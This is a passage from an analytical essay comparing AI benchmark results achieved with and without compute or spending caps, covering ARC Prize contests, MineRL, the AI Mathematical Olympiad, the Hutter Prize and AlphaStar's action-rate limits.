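ARC Prize guessed that a network trained on one puzzle at a time would score about 21%, but didn't run that experiment on HRM. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) later ran a very similar experiment on TRM in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They got at most 19.6% without pretraining, and 37.5% when the network first learned from 400 other puzzles. The original TRM, which learned all the evaluation puzzles together, scored 44.6%. Each setting was run only once, and the set-ups differ in other ways, but a rough accounting would attribute 20 points to a puzzle's own examples, 18 to practice on other puzzles, and 7 to the remaining differences.

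That training took a lot of compute for such a small network. With the larger of two training budgets, TRM was shown transformed pairs about 300,000 times for a typical puzzle with three examples, and the 400 puzzles took about 150 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Cutting the presentations to a twentieth reduced the time to 10 to 14 hours and lowered the score by a median of about five points. As in the capped Atari games, researchers used more computation to make up for limited data.

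The transformed copies also contain human knowledge. By rotating and recolouring a puzzle, a person teaches the network that these changes usually leave the rule the same. Chollet's formula penalises a system for this built-in knowledge but does not include the number of parameters.

Cognizant's design labels each cell with its row and column. It discards answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed size ratio, and ranks the rest by their estimated likelihood across several views. Training the model to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised the score from 70% to 76%. Cognizant attributes the result to a suitable representation of the problem.

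### Beyond the puzzles

The rules HRM and TRM have learned are less general than their scores suggest. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification code for the puzzle, but not the worked examples. It must have learned during training which change goes with which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training run. TRM works the same way, and when *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. TRM has found rules that apply to new grids, which is the kind of generality Blumer's theorem covers, but it can't work out new rules without more training.

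HRM and TRM also solve Sudokus and mazes, but researchers train a separate network for each, and the best design for one can fail on another. The TRM variant that solved 87.4% of Sudokus replaces attention with a simpler layer that suits small fixed grids. It solved none of the mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3%. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* describes a newer 150-million-parameter model as specialised for this kind of visual reasoning. It scores 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a running cost of $0.0007 a puzzle, and Pathway's plans include mathematics and ARC-AGI-2. None of these networks has a reported result on anything but grid puzzles.

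The nearest thing to an exception is AlexNot, which is not a neural network. Case and Danger present it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. With the help of hand-written pattern detectors, it searches for the short program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, also looked for short descriptions, and it recovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. But Case and Danger had to build that version separately, so only their principle carried over beyond puzzles, not anything the first program had learned.

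## The same tasks attempted with and without a spending cap

ARC Prize scores systems in a contest that caps what a program may spend while it solves the puzzles, and on an open leaderboard where entrants can spend far more. Both have run since 2024, which makes ARC the longest record of people attempting the same goal with and without a spending cap. Minecraft and competition mathematics offer shorter records.

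### The contest and the open leaderboard

Teams in the contest upload a finished program to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle runs it on hidden puzzles with no internet connection, so the program can't call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report that their program had at most twelve hours to attempt 240 puzzles on four Nvidia L4 chips, a modest type with 24 gigabytes of memory each. ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50 in 2025, or about 21 cents a puzzle. Teams must also publish their code to win a prize.

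The open leaderboard accepts any model and allows internet access. It also has a loose spending cap, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

The contest's cap covers only those twelve hours. Teams can train their models beforehand for as long as they can afford, or start from an open-weight model that someone else spent heavily to train.

The two tracks also use different puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a "private" set decides the prizes, while a "semi-private" set determines the standings during the contest. The open leaderboard also uses the semi-private set. ARC Prize (2024) warned that the ARC-AGI-1 sets did not seem equally hard for people, which makes comparisons between them difficult.

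The 2025 contest, on ARC-AGI-2, gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Team | During the contest | Final score on the private set |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% |
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All four did worse on the private set, by between 0.4 and 5.4 points. Some may have changed their programs in between, and a team that keeps the version with the best score so far is partly selecting for luck. So a gap of three or four points between the capped and uncapped tracks means very little, but most of the gaps in ARC's history are much larger:

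| Date | Puzzles | Best under the cap | Best without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Late December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | 87.5% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | 54% |
| Early 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | At least 84.6% |

### When a thousand times the compute made little difference

During the 2024 contest, which lasted about five months, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 under the spending cap rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI had the top score but kept its code private, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. Entrants on the open leaderboard could use the largest commercial models and about 1,000 times as much compute. The best of them, Jeremy Berman, reached 53.6%.

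The commercial models did badly without special software around them. GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview 18%. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020, so larger models had added only about five points in four years. Programs that searched through combinations of simple operations scored far higher than these models.

The open entrants mostly spent their money on more attempts from a model whose attempts were rarely right. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had GPT-4o write many short programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the worked examples, and scored 43%. More samples help only if the model sometimes proposes the right program. The ARChitects instead retrained a small model on each puzzle's own examples, as many of the small networks do, and ranked its answers by how likely the model rated them when the grid was rotated or reflected. This method makes good use of a small budget, and it isn't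 obvious what a thousand times as much compute would have added.

The puzzles may be another reason both tracks scored similarly. According to ARC Prize, the teams in the original 2020 contest had collectively solved 49% of the private set, all using some form of brute-force search. Both tracks may have solved the easy half and then got stuck on the rest.

The capped teams were solving different puzzles, so their programs could score higher together than any one could alone. ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of them could score 81% on the private set, though it would have been far too slow to enter the contest.

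### What o3 changed

OpenAI's o3 ended the tie in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings on the semi-private set:

| | Cheaper setting | Expensive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Words and symbols generated per puzzle | 335,000 tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
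| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The cheaper setting scored 20 points higher than the best capped entry. The expensive setting used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one and scored another 12 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

ARC Prize concluded that o3's success came from a new method, because "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Like o1, o3 reasoned at length before answering, so it could try another approach when one failed. But the method needed a lot of compute to get those results. When Nguyen and Trinh ran a 27-billion-parameter model under the contest's rules two years later, their four chips produced about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or roughly 88,000 for each of the 240 puzzles. The cheaper version of o3 used about four times as many tokens per puzzle. The expensive version used more on one puzzle than the contest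 computer could generate for all 240.

So the cap hindered progress very little while nobody had a good use for more compute, and a great deal once OpenAI found one. This fits the view that researchers need room to explore before they know what an ability will cost. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, but the capped teams trained on those puzzles too, so this is unlikely to explain a 20-point lead.

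o3 was a lot more expensive than a person. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

### Two years at almost the same budget

ARC Prize replaced its puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and doubled the contest's compute. Chollet and colleagues confirmed in a study that people could still solve every puzzle without training. The best score under the cap in that year's contest was 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle.

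The winner was NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers. Nvidia announced that their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It had beaten many such models, but the newest had already scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) reports 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 81 cents a puzzle and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20. The company Poetiq then added software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score to 54% and its cost to $31 a puzzle.

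The gap grew again in early 2026. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists scores of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Deep Think cost $13.62 a puzzle, 68 times as much as NVARC's program.

On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four capped teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Her entry ran offline with open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Entrants had four L4 chips in 2025 as well, so the capped score nearly quadrupled in a year on about the same running budget.

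This is the best result that supporters of caps have. The capped teams matched the score a frontier model had reached nine months earlier, at roughly a seventieth of the cost, and anyone can run their programs. But many laboratories released better models in those nine months, and the teams were free to build on them.

### How much came from the starting model

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments help to separate the two influences. They entered three open-weight models under the same limits, one at a time, and worked hard on each. Their scores are on the semi-private set:

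| Starting model | Size | Early score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 | 4 billion parameters | 28.96% | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, of which 6 billion are active at a time | Not stated | 56.67% |

With the 2025 winner's model, all their ideas together added about four points. Switching to the largest of the newer models added more than 23. They also built 12,000 artificial puzzle rules and used them to generate almost 96,000 training puzzles. No version of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on these did better than the version trained only on real puzzles. Generated puzzles had helped the highest-scoring teams in 2024 and 2025, so a method that works at one stage of a contest can stop helping at the next.

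The comparison isn't quite fair to Nguyen and Trinh's ideas, because the new model could be used in new ways. Most of the improvement in the 27-billion-parameter model came from how they ran it. The model thinks for tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it could use only about 62,000 tokens on each test grid. Nguyen and Trinh limited its thinking to 56,000 tokens and started one long attempt at every grid before allowing a second attempt at any. The model then wrote a short program for the rule it had found, and the system checked the program on the worked examples. When a program passed, its output was a reliable second answer.

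ARC Prize had tested Qwen3.8-27B with no time limit and got 42.4%, almost exactly what Nguyen and Trinh got from the same model with one. Running it without the limit cost 45 cents a puzzle, only about twice the contest's budget. For a model of this size, the cap barely affected the score, though getting that result took a good deal of work.

For the largest of the three models, the problem was memory. As in Kimi K2, each token uses only a few of the model's experts, but the computer has to store them all. On four small chips, this left little room for the text the model was working on, so it could attempt only a few puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed 216 of the 512 experts in each layer, mostly those that contributed least to solving ARC puzzles and writing code. Together with other memory savings, this made room for 3.6 times as much text.

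Removing experts is a good example of what a tight budget encourages. It is a clever and useful way to make an existing ability cheaper, but it also makes the model more specialised, because the remaining experts are the ones that matter for puzzles and programs. The model would probably be worse at other tasks, such as translating poetry.

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 contest relied on outside models too. ARC Prize's account of the leading capped entries in June 2026 mentions Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The cap didn't cover the cost of pretraining these models, and without them the 2026 contest would have looked more like that of 2025. The contest therefore shows how much a team with a small running budget can do after others have worked without that limit, rather than how far researchers would have got if everyone had worked under it.

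Frontier models may also have benefited from seeing ARC data in training, which has little to do with reasoning. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the puzzles' colours by ARC's own numbering, which the instructions had not mentioned. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. Newer open-weight models may have been too, in which case some of the capped teams' improvement also came from exposure to that data.

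### How far behind the capped teams were

ARC scores allow a rough estimate of the lag between uncapped and capped results. For each level, the table shows the date of an uncapped result and the latest date by which a capped team had reached a similar score. The contest stopped accepting entries on 2 November 2026.

| Level | Without the cap | Under the cap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | 56.67% by November 2026 | Up to 11 months |
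| About 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% in February 2026 | Four teams above 85% by November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| About 63% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% in September 2026 | 72.56% by November 2026 | Up to 2 months |

The real lags on ARC-AGI-2 are probably shorter, since some teams must have passed these levels before the deadline. The lag on ARC-AGI-1 is unknown because the contest switched to new puzzles three months after o3's result.

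The last row needs the most caution. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, and it scores players partly on how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. According to Faisal, the best frontier model in ARC Prize's standard set-up by December was Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2%. The capped winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, with Chen 1.4 points behind. But capped teams write their own software for the games, while the standard set-up is deliberately plain. With software that suits it better, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so by that measure the capped teams had not caught up.

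The nine-month lag is also a lag on one benchmark, not in general ability. Chen's program solves grid puzzles, while the frontier models that reached that score first could also write software and answer questions about tax law, and weren't built specifically for ARC. The field needed less than a year to reproduce one of their abilities on four small chips.

### Why the price fell 390 times in a year

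Costs outside the contest fell quickly too. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 a puzzle. A year earlier, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a score of 88% had cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle, about 390 times as much.

Most of that comes from the choice of starting point. The $4,560 version of o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, and the $26 version attempted it six times. Compared with the $26 version, GPT-5.2 Pro's price was only 2.3 times lower, but its score was also higher, at 90.5% against 75.7%, so the price drop alone understates the progress. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better than the $4,560 version with much less repetition.

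The original price is also an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't put o3 on sale when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize has since changed the estimate twice, each time applying the price of a different OpenAI model to the same number of tokens. At o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens, the expensive setting would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle, and the fall would be about 2,900-fold, though the technology would be the same. ARC Prize now uses $80 per million.

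Prices kept falling after that. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 50 to 60 cents a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, less than a fortieth of what o3's cheaper setting cost, and they score over 20 points higher. No contest forced developers to cut these costs, but they have commercial reasons to make their models cheaper. Advocates of starting without limits predicted that a costly demonstration would come first and savings would follow. The ARC contest probably sped up the savings for people who want a program they can run themselves, but it is hard to say by how much.

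### Diamonds in Minecraft

ARC's cap limits computation, while the MineRL contests, which William Guss and colleagues launched in 2019, limited both computation and experience. The task was to find a diamond in the computer game Minecraft, starting with nothing. A player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron to make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground for diamonds.

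Each agent could play for up to eight million frames, about four and a half days at the game's normal speed, and train for up to four days on a machine with one graphics chip. The organisers supplied about 60 million frames of recorded human play for agents to imitate. They also retrained the finalists' programs from scratch to check that nobody had used extra training. No entry found a diamond in 2019.

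In 2021 the MineRL organisers added an easier track that allowed any kind of solution, partly because the rules were putting newcomers off. Anssi Kanervisto and colleagues reported in "MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition" (2022) that entrants in this track obtained a diamond, while those in the stricter track made progress but did not. The limits on method therefore mattered, as well as the limits on practice. However, the strict track was meant to encourage general techniques, and a hand-written routine for finding a diamond isn't much use outside Minecraft.

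Two projects outside the contest later trained agents that got diamonds. For "Video PreTraining" (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keystrokes, and used the recordings to train a model that guesses which keys a player pressed in a video. They used its guesses to label 70,000 hours of internet video, trained an agent to imitate the players, and improved it through reinforcement learning. The agent learned to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes even longer than finding a diamond, and did so in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

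Danijar Hafner and colleagues, by contrast, used no human play to train Dreamer, which they described in "Mastering diverse control tasks through world models" (2025). Like Kaiser's first agent under the Atari cap, Dreamer practises on its own predictions of the game, so it learns more from each real frame.

| | Human play | The agent's own play | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL contest, 2019 | 60 million frames | 8 million frames (4.6 days) | One chip for four days |
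| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of video | 16.8 billion frames (27 years) | 720 chips for nine days, then 80 for six |
| Dreamer | None | 100 million frames (58 days) | One chip |

Dreamer needed far less hardware than OpenAI's agent, but it used twelve times as much play as the contest allowed. In an earlier version of the work, the first diamond appeared after roughly 30 million frames. An entrant who had invented Dreamer in 2019 would have had to stop at eight million, with no diamond and little sign that one was coming. Opponents of caps worry most about this outcome.

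A looser cap would have allowed Dreamer, though, and Dreamer is weak evidence for unlimited spending. It is a sample-efficient method of the kind MineRL was meant to encourage, and it ran on one chip. Hafner's team also built on the contest by using the MineRL environment and rewarding the same sequence of steps towards a diamond.

The three efforts did not attempt exactly the same task. OpenAI's agent did everything, including crafting, by moving a mouse and pressing keys as a person would. Dreamer could choose crafting as a single action, and Hafner's team made blocks much quicker to break, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break a block. Dreamer's lower cost is therefore partly due to its easier task.

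OpenAI released its agent, and the MineRL organisers gave it to entrants in their 2022 contest as a starting point. The contest set tasks that are hard to score automatically, such as building a house, and the leading teams built on OpenAI's model. As in ARC, people working under the cap could use, for free, work that had been done without it.

### Olympiad problems

The trading firm XTX Markets set up the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 to encourage open models that can do competition mathematics. In the round of its Kaggle contests that ended in April 2025, programs had five hours on four L4 chips to answer 50 problems, an average of six minutes each. The answers were whole numbers, so a computer could mark them.

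An Nvidia team called NemoSkills won the contest under its spending cap, with 34 correct answers out of 50. OpenAI ran an early version of o3 on 50 problems from the same contest without the cap. It solved 47 at its most expensive setting and 43 at its cheapest.

Most of the gap remained at the cheapest setting, so OpenAI's lead came mainly from a better model, not from spending more during the test. A team that started with a comparable model might have solved nearly as many problems with the cap as without it, much as Nguyen and Trinh's 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well under theirs.

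NemoSkills trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 3.2 million worked solutions to 540,000 problems. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had written the solutions. The team then had to make the model small and fast enough to finish in five hours, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits and stopping unfinished attempts once several others had agreed on an answer.

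## How limits in a benchmark are set, and how they mislead

The Olympiad contest capped hardware and running time, so NemoSkills needed a small, fast model. If the organisers had capped tokens or electricity instead, another team might have won. A cap rewards entrants for using less of the capped resource and more of any uncapped ones.

### Choosing what to cap

| What the rules cap | Example | What pays off | What stays free |
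|---|---|---|---|
| Money | ARC's open leaderboard | Models with low list prices | Training beforehand |
| Chips and hours | ARC and Olympiad contests on Kaggle | Squeezing a good model into little memory | Training beforehand |
| Training time | NanoGPT speedrun | Ideas that help early in training | Failed attempts before the record run |
| Samples | Atari with 100,000 steps | More calculation on each sample | Compute |
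| Actions | ARC-AGI-3 | Planning before each move | Thinking |

A spending cap can apply to any kind of system, but the organiser has to decide which prices to count. ARC Prize uses retail prices rather than the developer's cost of running the model, so a model looks more efficient when its developer cuts the price, even though the model hasn't changed. A hardware limit avoids this problem but favours methods that suit the permitted chips.

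Benchmark organisers, including ARC Prize, usually don't limit pretraining. They can time a program on their own machine, but they have no practical way to check what a company spent on a model years earlier.

Organisers may also find a cap hard to keep. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each evaluation run on its semi-private tasks to $10,000. In September 2026 ARC Prize published twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the cheapest cost $17,332. Leaving out the strongest model would have made the leaderboard less useful, but readers can no longer tell from the published policy which systems the cap kept out.

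### One cap or a whole curve

Instead of choosing one cap, a designer can plot each system's score against its cost. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives ARC-AGI-1 figures from August 2025:

| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 68% | About $1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | $0.03 |

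Each of the four models would win under some cap on cost per puzzle. Grok 4 is best at a cap of $2, GPT-5 at 60 cents, Mini at 20 cents and Nano at 5 cents. If an organiser published only the winner, the result would depend as much on the cap as on the quality of the models.

On the plot, moving from Nano to Mini adds 38 points for an extra 9 cents, while moving from GPT-5 to Grok 4 adds about 2 points for roughly 49 cents more. ARC Prize connects each model's results at different reasoning levels with a line, and says these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

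A contest with prize money needs a winner, so it usually caps the resources each entry can use. A curve of score against resource use is more informative for comparing methods, but it still leaves out any resources that aren't plotted, such as those used in training.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3's score does not depend on money or time. The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels and no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The game waits for each move because the designers wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes.

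ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says an intelligent system should save data, time, compute and risk, and represents all four by the number of actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

$$s_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the number of actions a typical person needed on level $l$, and $a_l$ is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes 100 actions against a person's 10 earns 1%, and one that takes 20 earns 25%. Without the square, twice the human number would earn half marks, which the designers thought too generous. (The technical report's formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow up to 1.32. The documentation says 1.15 is the most a level can earn.)

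The score for a game is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person 10 actions. An AI takes 100, 20, 10 and 8 actions on the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 0.01, 0.25, 1, 1.15 and 0, so its game score is

$$\frac{1(0.01) + 2(0.25) + 3(1) + 4(1.15) + 5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5} \approx 54\%$$

However well it had played the first four levels, it couldn't have scored above 10/15, or 66.7%.

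In practice, the AI in this example would not have got past level 1. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, because an AI slower than that would earn less than 4% for the level. But the levels come in order, so an AI that is slow to work out the first one never gets to try the later ones, which count for more.

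The human standard in the ratio has changed too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at launch in March 2026, the standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, and each level's score was capped at 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the revision. In at least one level, a player could unknowingly rule out the shortest solution early on, so a strict standard partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the standard on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 1.15, which increased scores by about half a point.

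A score of 100% is still higher than the average person would get, because the median it is based on covers only the people who completed the level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two testers solved each one. Two of 14 players finished bp35, one of the 25 public games, and six of 12 finished another, tr87. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

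### What an action count leaves out

Reasoning and tool use do not count as actions, so the rule penalises brute force in the game but not in a simulation. An AI that can work out the game's rules can try thousands of moves in its reasoning, or in a program it writes, and play only the best one. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do this in a set-up that let it run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools.

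Astra scored 99.9% in its best run on the 55 semi-private games, but its thinking made the run expensive, at $18,817 or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The score doesn't reflect this difference in cost.

ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score. The rule also measures how much experience a player needs, as its designers intended, and Astra did better than people on that measure. In one run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Without its limit, the formula would give a score of 4 for using half the human number of actions, so the limit hides most of Astra's lead.

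The designers had expected AI systems to still need far more moves than people even after they could finish the games. ARC Prize reports that frontier models instead tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with a short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the harness's builder. It had some evidence that the choice of harness mattered. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another with or without the harness. Its builders had worked from a few of the public games, and their strategies did not carry over.

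In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the minimal harness disabled part of its model. GPT-5.6 Sol generates private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. The model retained its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

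OpenAI kept the private reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

People often describe this as a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, which compares scores on different sets of games, since the 7.8% is ARC Prize's result on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, also a semi-private score. Adjusting for the difference is difficult because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its technical report, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy.

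OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings that customers get. François Chollet originally held that a general intelligence shouldn't need special help with a task that ordinary people can do without any, The Decoder reported at launch.

After OpenAI's results, Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use. He acknowledged that models would then run under different conditions, and thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

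OpenAI had the better argument about memory. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's thoughts imposes a limit that people didn't face. The Duke experiment was about hand-made strategies and had little bearing on this. The Decoder adds that ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already offered. If so, the same plain harness handicapped OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's.

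Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both at six levels of thinking effort, four of which are shown here:

| Thinking effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
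|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra did better with its thinking effort set to "none" than at maximum effort in the standard harness. In both setups, runs at the highest effort cost less than runs at the lowest, probably because the model finished the games in fewer steps. A spending cap that forced Astra to use less effort could therefore have increased the cost.

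The standard harness still usefully measures whether a model can decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But a low score could mean either that the model failed to understand a game or that it took poor notes, and the adapter result helps tell these apart.

The adapter is also not a clean test of the model alone. Outsiders cannot read the reasoning it stores. The technical report acknowledges that a commercial model may also use tools behind its interface without the testers knowing, so ARC Prize can withhold tools but can't ensure that a model has none. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to a built-in feature of o1.

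Chollet's distinction between general and custom-made software will get harder to apply as this happens. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Under Chollet's rule, whether that harness counts as general or custom-made would depend on how much of it Nvidia had designed for these games.

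Having two official figures also makes it easier to compare the wrong ones. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, measured with the adapter, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, measured with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in the same column, so readers could easily repeat the mistake.

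The choice of effort level matters less, but it also lets developers select which score to report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal and that the harness and reasoning level affect results.

### The Hutter Prize and large language models

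Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence has no term for compute, but Hutter also runs a contest that limits compute tightly. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress a sample of Wikipedia without losing any of it. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, and Hutter argues that good prediction requires understanding. In 2020 he increased the sample tenfold, to a billion bytes, and the prize fund to €500,000. The program must unpack the text in about 50 hours on one processor core, with 10 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. The size of the unpacking program counts towards the score.

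These limits have kept large language models out. Fifty hours for a billion bytes leaves about 0.7 milliseconds per four-byte token, enough for one core to do at most about 70 million operations. Even the smallest GPT-2 needs about 250 million. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the 2024 record with a program that blends many small predictors, which learn as they go through the text. It compressed the sample to 110.8 million bytes, about 5% less than the best result of 2019. During those five years, language models outside the contest went from GPT-2 to o1.

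Large models do compress better if we ignore their size. In "Language Modeling Is Compression" (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter, used the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to compress the same text to 8.3% of its length, compared with 11.1% for the later contest record. But Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are 140 times as large as the original. If both methods kept their ratios on longer texts, Chinchilla would win only on texts longer than about five trillion bytes. The length of the sample therefore affects which kind of program can win as much as the cap on hours does.

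Hutter answers complaints about the size rule by saying that without it an entrant could hide the whole text inside the unpacking program. He defends the computing limit as a fair and measurable way to hold everyone to computing power that is generally available. Both are good reasons for a contest among individuals, but the contest is not a good guide to the whole field's progress, since it excludes the systems that predict text best.

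### Speed limits in StarCraft and Dota

Some limits are meant to separate one ability from another. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a program that clicks fast enough can win battles with poor strategy, so DeepMind limited how fast its program AlphaStar could click. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute and MaNa about 390, so AlphaStar didn't seem to have won through speed.

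Players who watched the games pointed out that AlphaStar's speed rose far above human levels during fights. Its rules allowed up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. It could take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 a minute, and then pause. People also click repeatedly without effect, so an equal number of clicks did not mean equal control. AlphaStar could see the whole visible map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. A version that used a camera lost to MaNa in a live match.

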